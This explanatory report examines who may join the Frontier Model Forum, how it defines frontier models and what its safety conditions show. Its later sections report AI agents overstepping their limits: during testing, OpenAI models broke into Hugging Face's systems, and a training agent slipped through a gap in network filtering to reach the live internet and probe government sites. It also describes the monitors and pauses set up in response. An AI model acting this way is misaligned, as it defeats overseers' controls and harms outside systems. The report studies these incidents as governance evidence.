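# Who may join an industry AI safety consortium, and whether admission conditions change what members do

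## What industry AI safety consortia are and how they admit members

An industry AI safety consortium is a standing body that AI companies set up and pay for to work together on safety. Its members compete for customers and staff but face some of the same dangers, such as a user getting a model to help with a biological weapon or a thief trying to steal the model itself. Specialists from different companies compare their tests for these dangers, write up good practice and warn one another about new attacks. Because the body belongs to its members, they must also decide who else may join and on what terms.

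The best-known example is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a US non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, and few companies can build one. The Forum has stayed small, with six members in April 2026. Another industry body, the Open Secure AI Alliance, had more than 120 members by August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

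Anyone can read the briefs and technical reports the Forum posts online, including its advice on when a model's biological knowledge calls for extra safeguards, and outside experts attend its working group on biological risks. Only members get other benefits. Each has a seat on the board, and in March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Economists call this kind of benefit a club good, meaning that many can share it but the club can exclude outsiders.

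### Pledges, government consortia and self-regulators

Three other arrangements can be mistaken for consortia. The loosest is the voluntary pledge, a list of promises that companies sign, usually at a government's request. Seven AI companies made one to the White House in July 2023, a few days before the Forum's launch. A pledge has no staff or budget, and a company that breaks its promises has no membership to lose.

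A government can also run a consortium, with officials deciding who takes part. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, started one in early 2024. The Frontier Model Forum joined as a founding member on 8 February 2024, according to the news list on its *Publications* page, so an industry consortium can be a member of a public one.

A self-regulatory organisation goes further than either, because it sets rules for its members and can punish those who break them. The usual American example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokerage firms. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. The Forum has published no comparable rulebook or scale of penalties, and as far as outsiders can tell, a member that ignores one of its briefs faces no consequence beyond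 embarrassment.

Three of the Forum's founders now want something closer to FINRA. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a body without government oversight and gave a target date of late 2026 or early 2027. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that its standards would cover how companies test models before release, how they report safety incidents and how outside auditors earn certification. The companies had first hoped for federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough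 support inside the Trump administration. Nobody had yet specified what the new authority could do to a company that defied it.

The plan's backers want a body with more power to act than the Forum has, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of the same reporting. The body might take part directly in testing, and it would work out how the laboratories should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. The membership rules were still undecided. 李 reported that Meta and many developers of open models would probably not face the first round of evaluations, but could come under the standards later if their models grew capable enough.

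A company that can build frontier models is eligible to apply to the Forum but is not required to. Under the planned authority, such a company would have to undergo evaluation. But without a law like the one behind FINRA, it is unclear what would make an unwilling company comply.

### The Forum's members since 2023

The four founders announced the Forum on 26 July 2023 in a joint statement, which Google published under the title *Frontier Model Forum*. They invited other organisations that met their criteria to join. The Forum named Chris Meserole executive director that October and hired its first employee in March 2024. On 9 May 2024 it still listed only the four founders on its home page. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May.

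No company is known to have joined the Frontier Model Forum since Amazon and Meta. The Forum's *Membership* page listed the same six companies in June 2025 and April 2026, and its December 2025 annual report lists six board members, one from each company. The Forum's news list, whose latest item is from February 2026, includes no later new members.

It is less certain that all six are still members. In November 2026 the Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) covered the release on 10 November. The Frontier Model Forum's announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, contains approving statements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Meta. This is weak evidence that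 Meta has left, because a company can miss a press release for many reasons and the Forum has announced no departure. But trade bodies advertise arrivals more eagerly than exits, so the lack of an announcement doesn't prove that Meta remains. The Forum had six members in April 2026, and no change has come to light.

Only two companies have joined the Forum since it was founded, and both joined on the same day. The founders did not have to apply, and because they wrote the membership conditions, they were unlikely to include any they did not meet.

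### The conditions in 2023 and now

The founding announcement gave three conditions, each in a short line. The current list keeps the three headings but has much more text under them.

| Condition | July 2023 | Current list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | The firm develops and deploys frontier models. | The firm gives evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. |
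| Safety | The firm demonstrates a strong commitment to the safety of frontier models, including through technical and institutional approaches. | *Documentation:* the firm publicly acknowledges that frontier models pose public safety and societal risks, and publishes guidelines for evaluating and mitigating them. |
| | | *Safety review:* it gives evidence of processes that assess safety throughout a model's life and that may delay or suspend deployment. |
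| | | *Research and evaluations:* it gives evidence that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of societal impact. |
| Contribution | The firm is willing to contribute, for instance by taking part in joint initiatives and supporting the Forum's development and running. | The firm commits to taking part in workshops and activities, and to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. |

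The condition on capability became looser in two ways. The 2023 version asked for companies that "develop and deploy" frontier models, and the current one accepts those that can "develop or deploy" them. A cloud company that runs other firms' models for millions of customers could pass on the second verb alone. The condition has also moved from what a firm does to what it is able to do, so a laboratory with the staff and computing power for a frontier model might qualify before releasing one. (The Forum has rewritten its definition of a frontier model as well, and now counts models that beat everything in wide use for at least a year.)

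The Forum's membership page is inconsistent about whether members must both develop and deploy frontier systems. Its opening sentence seeks members with a clear ability to "develop and deploy" them, but the criterion a few lines below uses "or". The "and" may have been carried over from older wording. The "or" looks deliberate because it appears again in the annual report's summary of the criteria, and a firm that only deploys could reasonably rely on it. Applicants do face one new requirement, which is to supply evidence of their ability.

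The Forum's safety requirements have become stricter, or at least more specific. Almost any AI company could have claimed a strong commitment to safety in 2023. The current list requires specific things that a company either has or lacks, such as published guidelines and a review process that can delay a launch. Outsiders can check only some of them. The acknowledgement of risk and the guidelines must be public, but the evidence about safety reviews and research need only satisfy the Forum. The list also sets no standard of quality, so thin guidelines meet the requirement unless whoever reads the application decides otherwise.

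The Forum has also made its financial requirement stricter. Members once had to be willing to support the Forum, and now they must commit to doing so for at least three years. The Forum does not publish its fees, but they can be roughly estimated from its accounts. Members paid $2 million in dues in the year to June 2024, and the Forum's operating revenue in the following year was $3 million. Split equally among the four founders in the first year and all six members in the second, this comes to $500,000 per member each year, though larger firms may pay more than smaller ones. If that is the fee, a new member commits to at least $1.5 million, which would be trivial for Amazon but a real cost for a young company or a university laboratory.

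The longer list dates from the Forum's first year. In its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which the website Siviq reproduces, the Forum reported that it had established new membership criteria and an application process. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. They were probably the first companies to face the new criteria, and perhaps the Forum drew up the criteria with them in mind. The Forum has never described how it assessed either company.

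### Who decides

The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce rather than charities. According to its *Our mission* page, the Forum is funded by fees from member firms and does no lobbying, and a board of member representatives oversees its executive director.

In July 2023, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum promised to set up an advisory board within months, with members from a range of backgrounds and perspectives. As of September 2024, the Forum still wrote on its *Our mission* page that a global advisory board with people from academia and civil society would inform its work. That sentence was gone by September 2026, and the Forum's list of announcements includes no appointments to such a board. The board might not have had a say over admissions, but it would have put people with no stake in a competitor's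 application close to the decision.

In its tax return, the Forum wrote that voting members "have the exclusive right to appoint members" and that each may appoint one person to the board. "Members" here most likely means board members, because the Forum was responding to line 7a of the form, which covers the power to choose members of the governing body. The statement therefore doesn't establish who admits new firms.

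The existing members probably decide who joins, since they fill the board seats, provide the money, and have the executive director answering to them. Amazon and Meta presumably joined with the consent of four competitors. A seventh company would need the consent of the existing members, or of however many the bylaws require.

The Forum does not publish its bylaws. On its tax form, where it had to explain how the public could see its governing documents, it wrote that it had spent the year developing them and had added information about eligibility and governance to its website. The website has the membership criteria, a few sentences on governance and an email address for enquiries. It does not include a voting rule, so outsiders cannot tell how many votes an applicant needs or whether one founder can veto an application. The Forum has not said whether it has turned any company away or whether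 a rejected company can appeal. Neither the Forum nor any applicant has published an account of an application.

A firm must meet an admission condition before it joins and keep meeting any continuing condition to remain a member. Almost everything on the Forum's list reads as an admission condition. The promises to participate and provide funding concern future conduct, but only the funding promise has a minimum term. The Forum has published no schedule for rechecking members and no procedure for removing one. If a member weakened its safety guidelines the year after joining, nothing on the public record would oblige the others to act, though the bylaws might.

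Little has been published about how the Forum applies its conditions, so interpreting them depends mostly on their wording, and it is not obvious what a company would have to show to satisfy each one. It is also unclear whether such a body should admit companies broadly or selectively. The hardest question is whether the conditions change what companies do. Members may be more careful than non-members only because careful companies chose to join, which is a selection effect. A membership effect is a change in a company's practice that comes from joining or trying to qualify. The four founders never applied and the two entrants joined together, so they provide very little evidence for telling the two effects apart.

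## "Developing frontier models" as a condition

The capability condition depends on what counts as a frontier model, and the Forum has used two definitions. The founding announcement, published by Google in July 2023, described frontier models as large, versatile models more capable than the best existing ones. Read literally, this definition can cover a new model only briefly, because once released it is itself an existing model, and a competitor usually overtakes it within months. At most one company could qualify at a time, so the four founders could not all have met their own condition.

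They were probably thinking of the next generation of models, which they were about to build. The promises AI companies had made to the White House a few days earlier also concerned models more powerful than any yet released. This definition is a reasonable way to describe where new dangers might come from, but as a membership rule it would change a company's eligibility with every model launch.

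Taken literally, the 2023 wording could produce odd results. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its general index when the Chinese company Moonshot released it in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 53 each. Only Anthropic would have qualified that day, and Moonshot, which is not a member, was closer to qualifying than OpenAI and Google, two of the founders.

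For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use a range of conventional benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) or "high-risk capability assessments", which measure dangerous skills. A technical report from the Forum describes a test of this kind, in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, with and without a model's help, and researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Because the definition accepts either kind of evidence, a company could qualify with a model that is unremarkable at most tasks but unusually good at hacking.

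The Forum deliberately made the definition wider than the current state of the art to include more organisations that could contribute to its work. This makes sense because a company six months behind the leader has recently faced most of the same problems and may have solved some of them differently. The Forum gives no reason for choosing 12 months rather than six or 18.

### The 12-month rule in December 2026

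A company applying in December 2026 needs a model that beats every model that has been in wide use since December 2025 or earlier. One of these is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. It scores about 154 on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number.

It is easier to apply the rule by asking how far a model lags behind the leaders. Suppose the first model to reach the applicant's score came out *L* months ago. Every model older than that scored lower. If *L* is less than 12, the applicant therefore beats everything that has been available for a year, and passes. (Wide deployment can come some time after release, which only makes the rule easier to meet.)

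Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this lag for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He used an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, he found the day when a publicly available proprietary model had first matched its score.

On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Kimi and Ergo both qualify easily for now. To keep qualifying on this index, Amazon would need a better model by around 9 June 2027, and Kimi's developer would need one by around 1 September, when Fable 5.1 will have been out for a year.

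Amazon belongs to the Forum and Moonshot does not, yet Moonshot's model is about three months ahead of Amazon's. Other measures give similar lags for the best open models. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

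The choice of benchmark could still decide a close case. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the website LessWrong, compared models on 17 benchmarks and put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Even a ten-month gap is within the limit, but a laboratory three months behind the best open developer might pass on public benchmarks and fail on private ones, and the Forum's definition doesn't specify which benchmarks count.

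Tests of dangerous skills give similar results. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

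The same two models were even closer to proprietary models on general ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker on a personal website, puts DeepSeek's model 2.2 months and Z.ai's 3.4 months behind the first proprietary model of equal ability.

At least three companies outside the Forum (Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai) appear to pass its capability test, so something other than capability must explain why they are not members.

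### Eight hard cases

The 12-month rule defines which models count as frontier models, but the Frontier Model Forum requires only that a company be able to develop or deploy such models at scale. A company whose own models are too weak to qualify could therefore argue that it is able to build a better one, or that it runs other companies' frontier models for enough customers.

Amazon may have joined in one of these ways. When it became a member in May 2024, its own Titan models were much less capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. But Amazon had enormous computing resources and was running Anthropic's Claude for its cloud customers. If the 12-month rule was in force by then, the founders cannot have required an applicant's own models to meet it.

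The table applies the condition to eight cases, on the assumption that the Forum would still read it this generously.

| Company | Own model within 12 months of the frontier? | Other way to qualify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot | Yes | Not needed |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Not needed |
| xAI | Probably | Resources to build one |
| Nvidia | Unclear | Expertise and resources to build one |
| Mistral | Doubtful | Expertise, if its resources are sufficient |
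| Apple | Doubtful | Deploying Google's models |
| Cloud firm that only hosts models | No | Deploying other firms' models |
| Hugging Face | No | Deploying other firms' models, if its scale is sufficient |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, led the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025 with Grok 4. That model is too old to qualify in December 2026, but xAI has released stronger ones since and runs some of the largest AI data centres. It would be surprising if it failed on capability.

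The French company Mistral has a weaker case. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of key open-weight models, with two from Mistral in late 2023 and none between then and August 2026. Chinese laboratories released most of the later ones. Among the developers in the table, Mistral looks the most likely to fail this condition, though the timeline is selective and doesn't prove that the company is a year behind.

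Nvidia publishes open models under the name Nemotron. If Ergo was the best American open-weight model, as Raschka ranked it, then no Nemotron model scored higher. Nvidia's open models were therefore at least about six months behind the frontier, but they could have been eight or fourteen months behind. The exact gap may not matter much, because Nvidia designs the chips on which most companies train their models, and the Forum could hardly argue that Nvidia lacks the expertise or money to build a frontier model.

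Whether Apple qualifies depends on the word "deploy". In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini. Apple can put a Gemini-based model on hundreds of millions of phones, which is deployment at scale in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether this counts as developing a frontier model, because Google did most of the work.

It is also unclear whether a cloud company that only hosts models would qualify. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026, after which any cloud company with enough suitable chips could deploy a model that met the Forum's definition. If hosting is enough, dozens of companies might qualify without having trained a model. The phrase "at scale" would exclude the smaller ones, but the Forum sets no minimum number of users or chips.

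Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models. Its own SmolLM models are small by design and far from the frontier. Most of the site's visitors download a model and deploy it themselves. Hugging Face also runs models for paying customers, which gives it a better claim to being a deployer, though a weaker one than a large cloud company has.

None of these companies is on the Forum's list of members, but the list doesn't show why. A company may not meet the frontier-model condition, may never have applied, or may have applied and been refused. Outsiders can assess only the first possibility. They can more or less rule it out for Moonshot and DeepSeek. It is unlikely for xAI and plausible for Mistral and Hugging Face.

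The public record contains no evidence on the other two possibilities. A company could also meet the capability condition but fail those on safety or money. Nationality is not among the published conditions, though American firms might well hesitate to share details of their models' weaknesses with a Chinese competitor.

### Capability tests and compute thresholds

Legislators have mostly defined the frontier by the amount of computation used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. A company can estimate this number before training starts, so it knows early whether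 the law will apply, whereas it can test capabilities only once a model exists.

Computing power is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic has since clarified that this total includes training after the initial stage (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong, 2026). A model can therefore be among the best in the world and still fall below the 10^26 threshold that defines a frontier model under Californian law.

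Anthropic itself may still be a frontier developer under SB 53. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the same post, pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more compute. If even one of them did, the law applies to Anthropic.

A common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of Ergo's training compute: the initial stage of training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Raschka's catalogue lists Ergo with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active at a time, so each token takes about 3.3 × 10^11 operations. Ergo would cross the European threshold after roughly 30 trillion tokens and the Californian one after roughly 300 trillion. Developers of large open models in 2024 and 2025 typically reported using between 15 and 40 trillion. Unless Amazon used far more tokens, or a lot of compute in later training,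 Ergo is near the European threshold and well below the Californian one. Under the Forum's rule it is a frontier model either way.

Compute thresholds can also be too inclusive, because a model still exceeds them after it becomes outdated. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations. That would keep it above the European threshold in 2026, long after much cheaper models had outperformed it. The Forum's definition excludes a model once better ones have been in wide use for a year.

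Some researchers have proposed a third measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that laboratories use it to agree on limits to the pace of development. Loss measures ability more directly than computing power does, but as Kaplan explained, it leaves out the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A company that is strongest in that later stage would therefore look less advanced than it is.

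A capability test seems better for a club like the Forum. Applicants have usually released a model already, so they lose little by waiting for test results, and outsiders can check a benchmark score more easily than a claim about computing power. Companies need to know in advance whether a law applies to them, which is a good reason for laws to keep a compute threshold despite its errors. Another option is to rely less on thresholds. California's advisers have recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The planned standards authority will also have to define its scope.

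### What the condition is for

The Frontier Model Forum says it chose a wide definition so that more organisations can contribute, and it describes its work as drawing on its members' technical and operational knowledge. This suggests that it mainly wants expertise. A 12-month window and the option to qualify by deploying models both suit this purpose. Nvidia knows a great deal about securing the hardware on which models run. A hosting company sees how customers misuse models, and Hugging Face sees what people do with open models after downloading them. If expertise is the aim, all three deserve serious consideration, regardless of how their own models score. Mistral probably does too, since a team can understand safety testing well even if its products are a year behind.

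The condition might instead be meant to include the companies whose models could do the most harm. The Forum focuses on severe dangers, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. By this standard, Z.ai would be one of the first companies to invite. The safety non-profit SaferAI found Z.ai's model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI gave it.

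Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that a later Z.ai model, GLM 5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Apple would be a much lower priority, because the riskiest capabilities in its products would come from models that Google, already a member, has to assess anyway. If the Forum wants to reduce severe risk, its capability condition favours admitting Z.ai, but its safety condition counts against it, because a company whose models lack safeguards would have trouble showing a good safety record.

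A third possible purpose is to limit the number of members. Competitors may speak more frankly in a small group, which can also more easily keep a dangerous weakness secret. According to Mozilla, the four highest-ranked models on the Artificial Analysis index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. A rule that admitted only the developers of the top four would have excluded every company with only open models. The 12-month rule does not, and it becomes less selective as more laboratories come within a year of the leaders.

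This began soon after the Forum's last known admissions. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the proprietary frontier when it came out in January 2025. At least one company outside the Forum has therefore been able to meet the 12-month standard for most of the time since Amazon and Meta joined. If the members meant the capability condition to limit their number, it stopped working nearly two years ago.

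## "Demonstrated safety commitment" as a condition

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai appear able to pass the Frontier Model Forum's capability test, so their chances of joining depend largely on its safety condition. In 2023 the founders asked applicants to demonstrate a strong commitment to safety, which a company could try to do in four ways. It could publish a statement, such as a policy on dangerous capabilities. It could set up a process, such as a committee that examines each model before release. It could show a record of conduct, such as postponing a launch because its testers had found a problem. Or it could point to results, such as models that outside testers tried and failed to misuse.

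A company that does well on one measure of safety commitment may do badly on another. Companies sometimes ignore their own policies, and a committee with the power to stop a launch may never use it. A company can also follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model because its tests missed the danger.

The Frontier Model Forum lists its safety tests under the heading "Track record of safety", but they require little evidence of past conduct. The documentation test requires only a statement. The review test requires a process that "may lead to" a delay, so a company whose reviews have never delayed anything can still pass. The research test comes closest to assessing past conduct, since a company would naturally show its support for outside evaluations and studies by listing those it has already helped with.

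There are good reasons why none of the tests concerns results. Catastrophes are rare, so a company that has never caused one may only have been lucky. A company that looks hard for accidents and publishes them will also seem worse than one that doesn't look. By August 2026 every major AI laboratory had reported recent cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so requiring a clean record might have excluded most of the Forum's founders. Still, the Forum has to infer from documents and procedures whether a company is careful.

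### When a test tells careful firms from careless ones

The economist Michael Spence explained when such an inference works in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but can see whether the applicant has a degree. If less able people find a degree harder to get, the degree can show the employer who is able, even if the course taught nothing useful. The same reasoning applies to a consortium if four things are true:

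1. The existing members cannot see directly whether an applicant is careful.
2. A firm will pass the test and join if membership is worth more to it than passing costs.
3. Passing costs a careless firm more than a careful one.
4. Membership is worth more than the careful firm's cost and less than the careless firm's cost.

Suppose that membership is worth 10 to any firm. This figure and the costs in the table are invented. If passing the test costs careful firms less than 10 and other firms more than 10, only careful firms will join, and passing is good evidence of care.

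| Test | Cost to careful firm | Cost to careless firm | Careful firm's gain | Careless firm's gain | Who joins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demanding test | 4 | 14 | 6 | −4 | Careful firm only |
| Publishing a document | 1 | 2 | 9 | 8 | Both |

The document costs the careless firm twice as much as the careful one, but this doesn't keep the careless firm out, because its cost of 2 is far less than the 10 that membership is worth. A test can therefore satisfy the third premise and fail the fourth. A demanding test can also stop working if membership becomes more attractive. If membership were worth 15, the careless firm would pay the test's cost of 14 and join.

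Demonstrating a commitment to safety may be easier for a careful firm because it already employs testers and reviews its models, so it only has to describe what it does. A careless firm has to build these processes or fake them. If reviewers can't tell a real process from an invented one, the careless firm only has to fake them, and a written policy is easy to fake.

A large company can spare lawyers and engineers to write a long safety policy more easily than a small laboratory can, however careful the laboratory is. An admission test that takes a lot of staff time may therefore separate rich firms from poor ones.

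In Spence's argument, a degree can identify able workers without improving them. An admission test could likewise identify careful firms perfectly without making any firm more careful, which would be a pure selection effect. A test that every applicant passes cannot sort them, but it might still change behaviour by leading a careless firm to write down promises that its staff or a regulator can later hold it to.

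### Published safety frameworks

The obvious way to pass the documentation test is to publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published as they had promised at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and up to 100% if it made a full and firm commitment. Phrases such as "we may consider" lowered its score.

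| Company | Forum member | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | No | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% |
| xAI | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | 16% |
| Magic | No | 11% |
| Naver | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | 8% |

The median SaferAI score is 18%. The six members average 24%, and the other six average 14%. Members are furthest ahead on what SaferAI calls risk treatment, which covers security, safeguards against misuse and monitoring. They average about 30% there, compared with 12% for the others. On governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, members average 26% and the others 19%.

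Anthropic and OpenAI account for much of the members' lead. The other four members average 19%, and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored higher than any of them. (SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so that comparison deserves some caution.)

All six non-members in the table have published a framework, and most could probably pass the Forum's documentation test. Cohere's framework sets aside radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI on the grounds that research on them is immature, but even Cohere might pass, because the Forum's criteria do not list the dangers a company must cover. A published framework looks very much like the easily produced document in the invented example.

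The test would still have excluded some companies. At the time of SaferAI's study, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had promised frameworks in Seoul but not published them. DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. All three presumably had the resources to write one, but may have seen little benefit in doing so. If so, the Forum can use the test to identify companies that want to be seen as safe, which is useful but doesn't establish which companies are safe.

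The Forum could require a minimum score. With a pass mark of 18% on SaferAI's scale, all six members would qualify, and so would G42. At 20%, Microsoft and Amazon would fail. But the ranking depends a good deal on the grader. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other disclosures, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A consortium that adopted a pass mark would in effect let its chosen grader decide who could join.

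Better frameworks may be achievable despite the low scores. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. They also warned that they were scoring only what companies had promised. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them.

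The dates suggest that the Forum has not required a full framework. None of the founders had published one when they announced the Forum in July 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened, but did not publish theirs until February 2025. The Forum may have accepted other documents or a promise from them instead. The deadline that led them to publish came from a pledge that non-members had also made.

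Once every large developer has to publish a safety framework, publishing one no longer shows which developers would have done so voluntarily. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give one to regulators. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match both sets of rules.

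But SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, which makes it more expensive to make promises the company doesn't intend to keep. If a careless firm in the invented example expected to pay 9 in fines for broken promises, its document would cost 11 instead of 2, and it would stay out. For companies of OpenAI's size, $1 million is probably too little to be a deterrent, and it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

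### Reviews that may delay a launch

Most companies can show on paper that they have a review process. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model, which was the strongest part of their decision-making rules. But no company scored above 50% for a clear policy of halting development when it could not make a model safe enough, and eight scored 25% or less.

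OpenAI's review process leaves its leaders much discretion. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also do so during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. This easily meets the Forum's requirement of a process that may lead to delay, but gives little indication of whether the leaders would accept one.

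AI companies slowed development more than once in 2026. In August, OpenAI disclosed a slowdown that included a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from trial and error. It gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing that summer, and there was early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The second reason makes this the clearest case of a company slowing down on grounds set out in its own framework.

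The longer pause began with an accident on 20 September, when an agent in training that should have been using a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety argument had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to a company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped that training run and later halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

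OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but the wider halt may have been shorter. Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after the company disclosed other incidents on Friday 25 September. If so, most of the work stopped for about six days.

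By stopping training, OpenAI went further than the Forum's test, which concerns only deployment. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), though a company has an obvious interest in describing its own restraint as a sacrifice. An actual pause is much better evidence of a safety commitment than a policy that allows for one.

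However, the pause is ambiguous evidence that OpenAI is careful. OpenAI had just discovered that a control it relied on did not work, and lawmakers were pressing it after a summer of incidents. A careless company in that position might also have paused, for fear of lawsuits or new regulation. Outsiders can learn most about a company from a pause that nobody is pressing for, but they are least likely to hear about such pauses.

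The rules OpenAI introduced in August may be more informative, because they continue after public attention has moved on. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes automated monitors that should alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run, so pausing is no longer optional for at least one kind of event. OpenAI put the computing cost of the new monitoring at 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A careless company would need just as many chips but would value the added safety less, so its net cost would be higher, which is the kind of difference Spence's argument depends on.

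Anthropic took the opposite course that August. It argued that its safeguards were strong enough to make a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, and published a 186-page risk report in support. A sound review can also reach that conclusion, since a process that always or never led to a delay would be uninformative. Somebody outside the company had to check Anthropic's argument to tell whether it was right.

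### Weaker promises to pause

While OpenAI was pausing in practice, companies' written promises to pause had been getting weaker. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to stop development at specified danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, so its judgement is not neutral, but the wording of the companies' commitments supports the finding for at least three of the four.

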